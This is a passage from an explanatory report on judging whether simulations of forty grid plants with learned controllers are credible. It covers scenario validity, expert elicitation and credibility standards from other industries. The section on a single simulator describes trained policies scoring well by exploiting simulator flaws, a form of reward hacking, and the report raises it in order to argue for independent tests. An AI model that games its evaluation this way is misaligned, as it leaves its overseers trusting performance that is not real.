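In a network of 9 nodes, 0.3% of the generated scenarios broke a rule. In a network with 15 nodes and more connections, 15.6% did, nearly always because a node's state was inconsistent with the states of the nodes it depended on. A regional grid has far more dependencies than either network, so a planner should expect to need to check generated scenarios for these inconsistencies.

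Discarding the larger network's invalid scenarios left 84.4% of the original set but barely improved the probabilities. Although 99.7% of the smaller network's scenarios were valid, the model's estimate of how often one service would reach a high level differed from the reference simulator's by about 0.74 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the heatwave fault, suitable rules would require currents to balance at every bus, open lines to carry no power and solar panels to produce nothing at night. Rules about how equipment ought to behave are riskier. A plausible rule such as "a plant stays connected if no single dip exceeds its limits" would have rejected the real events in South Australia as invalid.

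### Testing what training held fixed

Scenarios can also be poor tests because they are too similar to the controller's training. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, studied a learned controller that performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and continues in the same direction, facing forwards. Its reported success rate was 90.11%, but only on dry asphalt and from one starting condition.

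Chandra Shekar and colleagues began with the ways a J-turn can physically fail, such as tyres losing their grip, and worked back to conditions that might cause each failure. They varied the weather, the wait before the turn, and two thresholds at which the controller moves from one phase of the turn to the next. They also varied the time of day and how long the simulation continued after the turn, neither of which should affect the turn. Running every combination took 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 simulated trials.

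The controller completed the turn in 215 of the trials, or 18.7%. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also required the car to have stopped spinning and sliding before the controller handed back control, a condition the training score did not include. Only 195 trials, or 16.9%, passed both tests. Day and night gave almost identical results, as they should have.

The 16.9% pass rate does not estimate how often the controller would succeed on real roads, because the trials gave every combination equal weight and varied two thresholds that are the controller's own settings. In a quarter of the trials, the turn began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road. All of these failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. But even with the best pair of thresholds, only 56.2% of trials passed, so the changed settings cannot explain the whole fall from 90%.

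The independent acceptance test also changed which settings looked best. One pair of thresholds had the highest rating, 54.2%, on a looser score built into the test software, but no trial with that pair passed the independent test. The controller typically stopped turning the car at about 158 degrees, and the car reached 180 only by coasting afterward.

The planner could apply the same protocol to the forty plants, varying the strength of the grid, the delay in the voltage measurement and the interval between dips if the vendor's training held them fixed. The acceptance test should differ from the training reward. If training rewarded average voltage, for example, the planner could require every plant to inject reactive power throughout a deep dip and to stop oscillating within a second of recovery. The planner could also vary something that should make no difference, such as the calendar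 date, to expose mistakes in the test setup.

Five dip depths, four intervals, four grid strengths and three delays make 240 combinations. At two minutes each, testing them all on real hardware would take eight hours. Varying one factor at a time would be quicker but could mislead. In the driving study, switching phase later helped at one reversing speed but prevented the car from completing the turn at another.

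Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried a search that started with the most extreme combinations and then traced the boundary between success and failure. It needed 631 trials instead of 1,152 and found 181 of the 195 successes, but it missed small, isolated groups of successes. A planner who searched for failures this way could miss a narrow band of voltages in which the policy fails.

### When one simulator does everything

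Varying the conditions does not help if the simulator is wrong about all of them. Suppose a vendor is choosing between two policies. Policy A would keep a real plant connected in 90% of deep voltage dips, and the simulator also gives 90%. Policy B would manage only 70%, but the simulator gives 95% because it leaves out stalled air conditioners, so training selects B. The vendor's tests then give 95%, and if the planner uses the same simulator, the planner's assessment does too, because it contains the same error.

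Training favours whatever policies score well, including those that benefit from flaws in the simulator. Learned simulators can have the same problem. López and Azarbahram replaced their wireless simulator with a generative model trained on 20,000 of its runs, and the two gave similar failure probabilities. This shows that the model copies the simulator well, but they compared neither with a real network.

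A second simulator, ideally from a separate team, can expose an error in the first. In the example, policy B would score lower in a simulator that included stalled air conditioners. As with the cascade tools compared earlier, agreement is weaker evidence when the simulators share data or models, so the planner should list how they differ.

Scenarios chosen independently of the vendor show whether a policy works only in the conditions it was trained on. Withheld cases, like the secret scenarios suggested for checking each retraining, are a stronger test, but a case becomes training data once the planner reports a failure in enough detail for the vendor to fix it. A planner who had 1,000 withheld cases and used up 100 on each quarterly update would need new ones after two and a half years. If every case runs in the same flawed simulator, the policy can pass them all and still fail on the grid.

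### Whether the simulator is still accurate

Only measurements from real equipment can reveal an error that all the simulators share. Chandra Shekar and colleagues used their simulator to find conditions in which a J-turn should be safe, then performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper at about 6 metres per second. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the 10-degree tolerance. But the simulated cars had reached sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. Their bodies also rolled only about a tenth as much as the real car's.

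The simulator was therefore adequate for predicting the final heading, at least at low speed, but useless for predicting forces. Two runs in the safest conditions are a small sample, and they don't measure its accuracy in conditions where it predicted failure. The planner has the same difficulty, because the tests that are safe to run on a live grid are mostly the least important ones.

The planner can record where each simulated run leaves the range in which engineers have tested its parts. Suppose laboratory tests support the air-conditioner model down to 70% of normal voltage. In a run where voltage falls to 60%, everything after the voltage drops below 70% depends on a model used outside its tested range. Engineers can still use that run to decide what to test next, but the planner should not count it as evidence that the region would survive.

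In splitting, the last probability is the doubtful one because it describes a grid that is already failing, whereas the probability that a first plant disconnects may rest on well-tested models. The planner should report all four probabilities separately, since a combined figure of 1 in 10,000 looks precise and would hide the weakness of the last one. Where no data support a figure, the planner can leave the scenario without a probability or ask experts for one.

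## Can expert judgement replace missing data?

Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to turn specialists' opinions into probability distributions. Engineers and regulators use it when nobody can measure a quantity before a decision is due, including for volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and nuclear accidents. For the forty plants, a panel could estimate the chance that the learned controllers respond wrongly to the heatwave fault. The planner's trust in that estimate should depend on the experts, the questions, and whether anyone has checked the experts' earlier estimates against known answers.

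### From a question to a distribution

A question put to experts needs a single answer that someone could in principle measure. One example is "If voltage at the plant falls to 60% of normal for a tenth of a second, how much reactive power will the plant inject, as a share of its rating?" The question "Are the controllers reliable in a heatwave?" has no such answer. The experts also need to know the version of the policy, the temperature and the plant's output before the dip, or they will answer different questions.

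The organiser then collects the evidence in one document and trains the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities. Each expert describes a distribution with a few percentiles. For example, an expert who gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of −0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 believes there is a 5% chance that the plant absorbs more than 0.2 of its rating, a 50% chance that the value is above 0.6, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.8.

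The wording and order of questions can shift experts' answers. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes asking people on training courses about the number of Muslims counted in England and Wales in the 2011 census. One group gave the probability that the number exceeded 8 million, then the probability that it exceeded 2 million. Another group answered the same questions in reverse order. The group that started with 8 million gave higher probabilities for both. A planner who opens with "Could the plant absorb half its rating?" may likewise push experts' estimates towards absorption.

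Finally, the simplest way to combine the experts' distributions is equal weighting, which averages their probabilities. A common mistake is to average their ranges instead. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example with two experts. One is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the other is equally sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their ranges gives 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the quantity to lie, while averaging their probabilities keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

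### Cooke's classical model

Equal weighting gives a careful expert and a reckless one the same influence. In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, experts also answer test questions from their field. The organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not know them when they respond.

An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% values divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should land in them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula that measures the mismatch:

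T = 2N Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

Here N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the share of true answers in bin k, and pₖ is the expected share. An empty bin adds nothing to T. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly accurate expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts read this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions. Expert A's 90% intervals contain nine of the true answers, and expert B's contain four.

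| Expert | Answers in each bin, lowest to highest | Inside the 90% interval | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| C | 1, 9, 0, 0 | 9 | 13.9 | 0.003 |

Expert C's intervals also contain nine of the ten answers, but all ten are below C's 50% values. C consistently guesses too high and scores almost as badly as B.

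The other half of the score is informativeness, which is higher when an expert's distributions are more concentrated. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling informativeness corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval. An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times informativeness, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions.

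Even if narrower intervals made B twice as informative as A, B's product would be 0.0036 and A's would be 0.68. A would therefore get 99.5% of the weight between the two, because B's intervals missed six answers out of ten.

The chi-squared calculation assumes that the test questions are independent. Ten questions about voltage dips in the same storm would not be independent, because one surprise about the storm could push every answer into the same bin. Calleo studied three panels whose test questions covered related quantities, such as terrorist attacks in different regions. Under the main assumptions, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each added question helps less, and if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

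### The Sheffield method

In the Sheffield method, experts talk to each other instead of taking a test. O'Hagan, one of its developers, recommends four to eight experts and a trained facilitator, who leads them through these steps:

1. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median and quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts.
2. The facilitator reveals everyone's numbers, and the experts explain their differences by pointing to the evidence.
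3. The group agrees on the probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after hearing the discussion.
4. The facilitator fits a curve to those probabilities, and the experts check what it implies.

The imaginary observer lets experts who still disagree settle on one distribution without pretending to agree. O'Hagan prefers quartiles to 5% and 95% values because of experiments like one in which people planned a taxi ride to an airport. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether they were asked for a time they were 95% confident of beating or one they were "almost sure" of beating. The sample was small, but the result suggests that many people cannot tell 95% confidence from near certainty. This is a concern for Cooke's method, which uses 5% and 95% values, although its test questions should identify experts who judge them badly.

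During discussion, junior experts may defer to senior ones, and the wish to agree can make the group overconfident. The facilitator therefore has to challenge the group's distribution if it is much narrower than the individual experts' distributions for no good reason.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared Cooke's method, the Sheffield method and equal weighting on ten test questions about motor neurone disease. Cooke's method gave the most accurate central estimates. The Sheffield method did best on two measures that score the whole distribution, and equal weighting was close to Cooke's method on both. But the study had only three experts, and they answered the questions alone before discussing them, which gave the Sheffield method the advantage of a second attempt.

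Performance weights can depend heavily on a few questions. In that study, one expert gave very different answers from the others on four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages, and received no weight. Without those four questions, the same expert would have had the largest weight, 45%. The expert's views moved closer to the others' when the group discussed the questions, so the unfamiliar scale may have caused the different answers.

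### How much performance weighting helps

Most experts misjudge their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Combining the experts' distributions usually gives better results, but researchers disagree about whether weighting the experts by performance improves them further.

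The quantities that experts estimate seldom become known later, so researchers have to check the experts' weights on the test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.001. The combined score, accuracy times informativeness, was typically 1.44 times as high with performance weighting as with equal weighting.

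Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 42 of them, and its score was typically 1.63 times as high. The gain came from narrower distributions, since performance weighting had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss is modest. But a planner who mainly fears understating the risk of a cascade gains little from a narrower range that is slightly less accurate, so equal weights may be the safer choice for the forty plants.

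Combining experts' full distributions improves the central estimate more than weighting the experts by performance does. Averaging the experts' medians gave typical errors 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Errors with equal weights were therefore only about 1.13 times as large as those with performance weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200 with either kind of weight.

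Earlier checks were less favourable to performance weighting. Colson and Cooke recount that Robert Clemen found it ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These researchers removed one test question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Cooke objects that this is biased, because removing a question an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the analyst scores that question. The objection is sound, although it doesn't show how large the bias was in those studies.

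Bolger and Rowe doubt that ten questions can rank experts. According to Williams and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. To test the broader claim that good scores are luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. The real panels showed differences between experts that shuffled panels would produce less than about once in a million tries. So some experts are better than others, though a short test cannot measure precisely by how much.

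Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large favourable studies, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis. O'Hagan raises a more basic limitation: these studies check predictions of the answers to other test questions, not of the quantities the panels met to estimate. The test questions and those quantities are probably similar enough in most fields, but they may not be for the forty plants.

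### What nuclear regulators learned

For decades, nuclear regulators have had little data from severe accidents. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), a study of five American nuclear power plants. Its analysts needed quantities that had never been measured in an accident, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. A 1987 draft had drawn heavy criticism for the way it used expert opinion. For the final version, the analysts trained panels of experts and gave them time to study the evidence. They helped the experts break hard questions into parts, interviewed them individually and recorded their reasoning. They then combined the answers with equal weights and published the risk estimates as ranges.

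Two studies of earthquake risk showed that formal elicitation can still go wrong. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, working for power companies, asked experts about earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare. Livermore's mean hazard estimates were far higher than the Institute's at many of the same sites, although the medians were closer. One reason was that one Livermore expert's model predicted much stronger shaking than the other experts' models did.

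Invented numbers show how one expert can have this effect. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is

(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001)/5 = 0.000208

or about 1 in 4,800, which is 21 times the median. The fifth expert might have spotted something the others missed or might have made a mistake. Neither the mean nor the median reveals which, and somebody has to examine the model.

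The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated the disagreement and concluded that it came more from procedure than from earth science. Its 1997 report became the basis of the NRC's SSHAC guidelines. In a full SSHAC study, some experts act as proponents, who argue for particular models, and others act as evaluators, who question the proponents and test each model against the data. A team then builds a distribution meant to cover the centre, body and range of technically defensible views. The team may give an outlying model little weight, but it has to explain why. Independent reviewers follow the work from the start. The NRC's current guidance is *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018).

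The process would help the planner by forcing people to defend their models. But a full study can take years, and the vendor may retrain the policy every three months. Seismologists can also draw on thousands of smaller earthquakes that follow the same physics as large ones, but a policy's response to small dips may have little in common with its response to deep ones.

### The missing test questions

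The planner could easily write test questions about ordinary dips, which have been recorded, but could not use them to identify the experts who understand deep dips. Suppose one expert expects the policy to follow the droop rule, 2d, and another expects 2d − 20d³. The two formulas give nearly the same values for shallow dips, so the experts could get almost the same score even though they expect opposite responses at 60% of normal voltage.

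Blackouts elsewhere make poor test questions because good experts have already read the reports. Laboratory results are more promising. The planner could ask the panel to predict the results of a hardware-in-the-loop test at 60% voltage before releasing them, which would test how well the experts understand the controller in that state. Their judgement would no longer be needed for the voltage dips tested, but their scores would still help the planner weigh their predictions for untested combinations. The scores would be a poor measure of how well the experts understand a whole region at 60% voltage, because no laboratory can reproduce one.

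Suitable experts are also hard to find, because few people understand both grid dynamics and trained neural networks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk described the same shortage in other fields. They said that meaningful estimates require experts who understand both AI and the field in question, and that such experts are very rare.

A larger panel does not help much if its members learned from the same simulator. If n equally accurate experts make errors with correlation ρ, their average is about as accurate as that of

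n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent experts. In the motor neurone study, the errors of two of the experts had a correlation of 0.68, which Williams and colleagues describe as typical. At that level, eight experts are worth 1.4 independent ones, and no panel of any size is worth more than 1.5. If the regional simulator leaves out stalled air conditioners, everyone who formed their intuitions on it may expect voltage to recover too quickly.

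Replacing people with AI could make this worse. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes that one language model play every member of a panel, which would be cheaper than a workshop and easy to repeat, but the simulated experts would all share that model's training and mistakes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites promising results in which AI estimates correlated closely with human ones, but also warns of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of AI. The planner could reasonably add a language model to the panel, score it on the same test questions as everyone else, and count it as one expert however many roles it plays.

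Even a well-run panel cannot supply a fact that none of its members knows. Before September 2016, a panel of grid engineers would probably have given almost no weight to the dip counters in South Australia's wind farms, though a turbine engineer might have mentioned them. The panel for the forty plants should therefore include people who write the vendor's protection code and people who set up the plants on site.

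### Questions that experts can answer

Experts can often describe how something might fail even when they cannot say how likely it is. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, names several ways AI could contribute to cascading failures, including unexpected interactions between AI systems, and adds that technical uniformity makes cascades worse. The forty plants could have both problems, since their identical controllers would be reacting to each other's effect on the voltage. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and security in critical infrastructure, lists similar open questions, such as when AI systems amplify a spreading failure instead of dampening it. The planner can turn each mechanism an expert panel names into a scenario to simulate.

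Experts may also know bounds well. An inverter engineer may have no idea what the policy will do at 60% voltage but be almost certain of the maximum current the electronics can carry. That figure is enough for the worst-case simulation, in which all forty plants behave as badly as their hardware allows.

Where the planner does need a probability, the panel can estimate one link at a time, so that nobody has to be expert in everything. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach to harm from language models. Experts estimate each parameter separately, discuss the results and then revise them, under a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For a cascade that starts with a wrong response by the controllers, the planner might get these ranges:

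| Link, given the heatwave fault and the links above it | Who estimates it | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at most of the plants falls to 60% or below | Grid engineers | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The controllers respond wrongly | Controller and machine-learning engineers | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| A cascade follows | Grid and protection engineers | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the low values gives 0.15%, and multiplying the high ones gives about 38%. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat narrower, because all three links are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. The high estimate for the controllers is 60 times the low one, while the other two links each vary by a factor of about two. Testing the controllers could therefore narrow the range, whereas another workshop on load models would barely change it.

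A simulation of the whole region has far more than three uncertain inputs, and experts will not sit through a full elicitation for each. O'Hagan describes a shortcut from European food safety guidance, in which the organisers first give every quantity a quick estimate and a rough range. A sensitivity analysis then shows which quantities change the result, and the organisers carry out a full elicitation only for those.

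The planner should also record where experts disagree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that models with very different absolute estimates can still rank the same safety measure as most helpful. Experts may likewise favor the same measure, and the planner could then choose it without knowing whose probability is right.

Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a wrong controller response at 1% and another puts it at 60%. Their average is about 30%, which neither believes. When the facilitator asks for reasons, the first engineer says a hand-written fallback takes over whenever voltage drops below 90% of normal. The second agrees that the fallback exists but thinks it takes 200 milliseconds to act, by which time the dip would be over. A laboratory with one of the controllers could measure the delay in an afternoon.

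## How can partial evidence be combined into a judgement of credibility?

The planner's evidence on the forty plants could now include laboratory runs on one controller, simulated heatwaves, the vendor's disclosures and a panel's estimates. None of it records a real region going through the heatwave fault. A credibility assessment is a documented judgement of whether such evidence is adequate for a simulation's context of use. Makers of medical devices, spacecraft and nuclear reactors already have procedures for this, because they also depend on simulations of events they can't safely stage.

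### Procedures from other industries

For medical devices, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard called V&V 40 in 2018, and the FDA extended it in its 2023 guidance. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, sets out the guidance in nine steps:

1. State the question of interest, which must be about the real world and not about the model.
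2. State the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk, meaning the chance that the model leads to a wrong decision and the harm that would follow.
4. List the evidence to collect.
5. Decide how rigorous each piece of evidence has to be, given the risk.
6. Argue in advance that this evidence will be enough if it turns out as expected.
7. Carry out the work.
8. Judge whether the actual results are enough.
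9. Write the report.

*Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* applies V&V 40 to a problem much like the planner's, in which engineers use simulated patients to test devices that adjust treatment automatically. The paper splits model risk into the model's influence on the decision, compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. Both are high for the forty plants, because no other evidence covers the whole region and a wrong decision could black it out.

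V&V 40 has 23 credibility factors, according to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*. Some rate a test's relevance to the context of use, a category that *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists as "applicability". A flawless test of the controller at 90% of normal voltage would therefore rate highly for rigour but poorly for applicability to a 60% dip.

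*Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* explains that the FDA's device guidance leaves out standalone trained models and that an ASME subcommittee is working on a separate framework for them. Draft guidance for drug trials does cover AI models. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) describes that guidance's central document, a plan that sets out the question, the context of use, the model risk and how the developer built and tested the model.

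NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) applies to every kind of model, and its handbook, NASA (2026), assesses credibility on eleven factors. Some concern the model's development, such as the source of its data, and others a particular use, such as the quality of the inputs. Scores run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a vendor's guide, explains that a 4 for validation requires every output to compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. No simulation of the heatwave fault could score a 4, because no real data from that state exist.

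Under the handbook, developers of trained models should show, for instance, that the training data include abnormal conditions and are not so clean that the model cannot handle noisy inputs. A trained stand-in for the controller would have to meet these conditions. It would also keep every limitation of the model it imitates and add some of its own. The policy itself is part of the real system, so if the planner runs the installed code, there is no model of the policy to validate. The planner only has to check the policy's inputs and responses.

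Nuclear regulators cannot stage a full reactor accident, so they depend on smaller experiments. Under NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), an applicant describes the accident and ranks the physical phenomena in it by importance. The applicant tests the model of each important phenomenon against separate-effects experiments, which isolate that phenomenon. The applicant also tests the whole code against integral experiments, in which several phenomena interact. All these tests must use the same frozen version of the code, and the remaining uncertainty must be smaller than the safety margin.

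Most test rigs are smaller than a reactor, so the applicant also needs a scaling analysis. The analysis identifies the dimensionless numbers, such as ratios of forces, that govern the accident and checks that they are similar in the rig and the plant. *Using Deep Learning to Explore Local Physical Similarity for Global-scale Bridging* (2020) warns that a calculation that errs on the safe side for a small rig may not do so at full scale.

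NRC reviewers also compare every important measured quantity with the code's prediction, because errors can cancel out. In one case, a code predicted the fuel cladding temperature well but got the proportion of steam in the core wrong. The first step, ranking the phenomena, is less rigorous. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) objects that the ranking depends on subjective judgements that the procedure leaves implicit.

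The NRC wrote this plan for physics codes, but one of its rules also suits learned controllers. Reactor codes contain formulas fitted to data with no physical theory behind them, and reviewers must confirm that these formulas were tested over the full range of conditions in the accident. A policy is also a formula fitted to data, so for the forty plants the rule would require tests at 60% voltage, however well the policy performed at 90%.

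### From one controller to forty

*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) arranges tests in a pyramid. The bottom level consists of tests of single components, which are cheap, well controlled and numerous, so engineers can use them to tune the parts of a model. Tests higher up involve more parts at once and produce less data, with more noise. Tests at the top use the real system or something equally complex, and are valuable mainly because they can reveal phenomena that nobody thought to model.

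For the planner, the bottom level is a single inverter or air conditioner, the middle level is a complete plant with its transformer and relays, and the top level is the region. The top level has no experimental data, because nobody will lower a whole region's voltage to 60% for a test.

Good results at lower levels cannot fill that gap. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) studied models that carmakers assemble from suppliers' parts. They point out that acceptable errors in each part can add up to an unacceptable error in the assembly, and that connecting the parts can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone.

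Forty identical controllers acting on the same voltage can do this. Suppose a fault lowers the voltage by a fraction D. Each controller measures the current drop, d, and one step later injects reactive power equal to g × d times its plant's rating. A single plant injecting its full rating raises the voltage by a fraction z. With n plants, the drop at the next step is

dₖ₊₁ = D − nzg dₖ

Each step thus multiplies any disturbance to the voltage by −nzg. If z is 0.01 and g is 3, the multiplier for one controller is −0.03, so the disturbance nearly disappears after one step. For forty controllers the multiplier is −1.2. They all inject too much at once, the voltage overshoots, they all cut back too far, and after ten steps the swing is about six times its original size. If g were 2, the multiplier for forty would be −0.8 and the swings would die away.

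The instability occurs only when the controllers act together. A laboratory test of one controller with g at 3 would therefore look excellent if the simulated region left out the other thirty-nine, even with a perfect network model.

Studies of conventional inverters have found similar effects. *Synchronization Stability Analysis and Enhancement of Grid-Tied Multi-Converter Systems* (2020) shows that adding converters to a shared connection increases the current through it and the voltage drop across it, so the group can lose its stable operating point more easily. *Singular Perturbation and Small-signal Stability for Inverter Networks* (2019) modelled 25 identical inverters. At some power levels, a static calculation found a workable voltage that the inverters could not hold in a dynamic model.

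The nuclear method makes it possible to test the group without forty controllers. In this simple model the product nzg is dimensionless, so it can serve as the scaling number. Two real controllers on a simulated grid with z at 0.2 have a product of 2 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.2, the same as forty controllers with z at 0.01, so the growing swings would appear in the laboratory. But two controllers cannot reproduce forty slightly different delays and locations, and the planner would have to study this scaling distortion in software.

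The planner must also establish that the tested controller represents the others. If the controllers run identical code, a bad response found in one is present in all of them. But the plants may not all have the same version. If four of the forty were still running an old one, and the planner checked five plants at random, the chance of missing all four would be about 57%. Comparing the digital fingerprints of all forty files would show, with little effort, whether any differ.

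### How uncertainty passes through the links

Some of the planner's uncertainty comes from random variation, such as where a fault occurs and which plants are out for repair that day. The rest comes from not knowing facts such as whether air conditioners stall at 60% voltage. NASA calls the first kind aleatory and the second epistemic. More research can reduce only the epistemic kind.

To keep the unknowns separate from the random faults, the planner can run one loop of simulations inside another. The outer loop picks one possible answer to each unknown, such as that air conditioners stall. The inner loop simulates 1,000 random heatwave faults with those answers fixed. For example, 2% of the faults might start a cascade if air conditioners keep running, and 60% if they stall.

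If both answers seem equally likely, the average is 31%, which is a fair estimate for the next fault but misleading for several. If every fault had an independent 31% chance of starting a cascade, the region would have a 0.69⁵, or 16%, chance of getting through five faults. But air conditioners that stall in the first fault will stall in the others too. The correct chance is

(0.98⁵ + 0.40⁵)/2 ≈ 46%

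The 31% average also doesn't show that the best next step is a laboratory test of air conditioners, which could move the estimate to about 2% or about 60%. Either result would be far more useful than 31%.

Uncertainty can grow sharply as it passes from one link to the next. Suppose the load model puts the voltage after the fault between 70% and 80% of normal for the next three seconds, and every plant disconnects after two seconds below 75%. If each plant is producing 100 megawatts, ten percentage points of uncertainty in the load link become 4,000 megawatts of uncertainty in the protection link. *Algorithm for Model Validation* cites threshold effects like this as a reason engineers cannot validate an electronic circuit one component at a time.

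*Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) proposes a method for systems whose parts have been measured separately but never together. The method carries the mismatch between each model and its real component through to the final output, to support a claim that the whole system rarely fails. In its setup, each component feeds the next, so the planner could not apply it directly to a grid, where the controllers change the voltage that they then measure. The planner could follow that loop through many short time steps, but the error bounds would probably become too wide to be useful.

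### When models agree

If two simulators both predict that the region survives, their agreement is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose each simulator would wrongly predict survival in 20% of the cases where the real region would collapse. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4% of those cases. But if they share a load model whose flaws make both wrong in 15% of those cases, and their remaining errors are independent, adding the second simulator reduces the risk of a false assurance only from 20% to about 15.3%.

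Comparing simulators is still a good way to find programming mistakes, which two teams are unlikely to make in the same place.

Engineers often treat agreement between models as validation. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviewed 160 documents about data centres and similar loads and found several papers that used the word "validation" for agreement between two models. Draft rules from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, require owners to compare their simpler models with an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model and to test the equipment, but they don't require owners to compare any model with the facility's measured response.

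Cheerla found no case in which anyone had frozen a model of a particular data centre and then successfully tested it on a measured disturbance not used to build it. Two studies compared a standard model with real events, and both reported a mismatch. In one, the simulated current differed from the recording by 112% in a deep voltage dip and 22% in a shallow one. Refitting the model reduced the errors to 9% and 6.6%, but each event needed its own set of parameters. Cheerla classified all the documents alone, and another reader might classify some differently, but this is unlikely to explain the lack of a successful test.

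### The evidence for the forty plants

Cheerla judges individual claims by asking eight questions, including whether the object measured is the object the claim is about and whether engineers froze the model before the comparison. A claim that passes all eight is released. Other claims are made conditional on stated assumptions, narrowed to what was measured, or held because essential evidence is missing or contradicts them.

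The table below sets out the planner's evidence similarly. The planner in this illustration has finished a reasonable programme of tests, and none went badly. The gap between the range tested and the range needed is what the National Academies call the "nearness" of the observations to the prediction.

| Link | Evidence | Range tested | Range needed | Remaining assumption | Result that would overturn it |
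|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and demand | Forty years of records | Up to 41°C | 43°C | Demand keeps rising with heat as it has so far | Much higher demand in a similar region at 43°C |
| Network | Circuit laws, recordings of ordinary faults | Dips to 85% in this region, far deeper elsewhere | Dips to 60% | The line and transformer data are right | An ordinary fault that the simulation gets wrong |
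| Customers' equipment | Laboratory tests of air conditioners | Down to 70% voltage | 60% | Few units stall between 70% and 60% | Many units stalling in a test at 60% |
| One controller | Hardware-in-the-loop tests of the installed version | Up to ten dips to 60%, evenly spaced | Any plausible sequence of dips | Untested sequences cause no worse response | Absorption of reactive power in any deep dip |
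| Forty controllers | Two real controllers on a scaled grid, forty copies in software | Two real units with equal delays | Forty units with unequal delays | Small differences between plants cause no new oscillation | Swings that grow when the simulated delays vary |
| Protection | Settings from all forty plants, tests at one | One plant | All forty during a slow recovery | No plant has an unlisted function that can trip it | Any trip that the listed settings cannot explain |
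| Operators | Control-room drills | Familiar emergencies | Many simultaneous alarms | Operators do no harm in the first five minutes | A drill in which they make matters worse |

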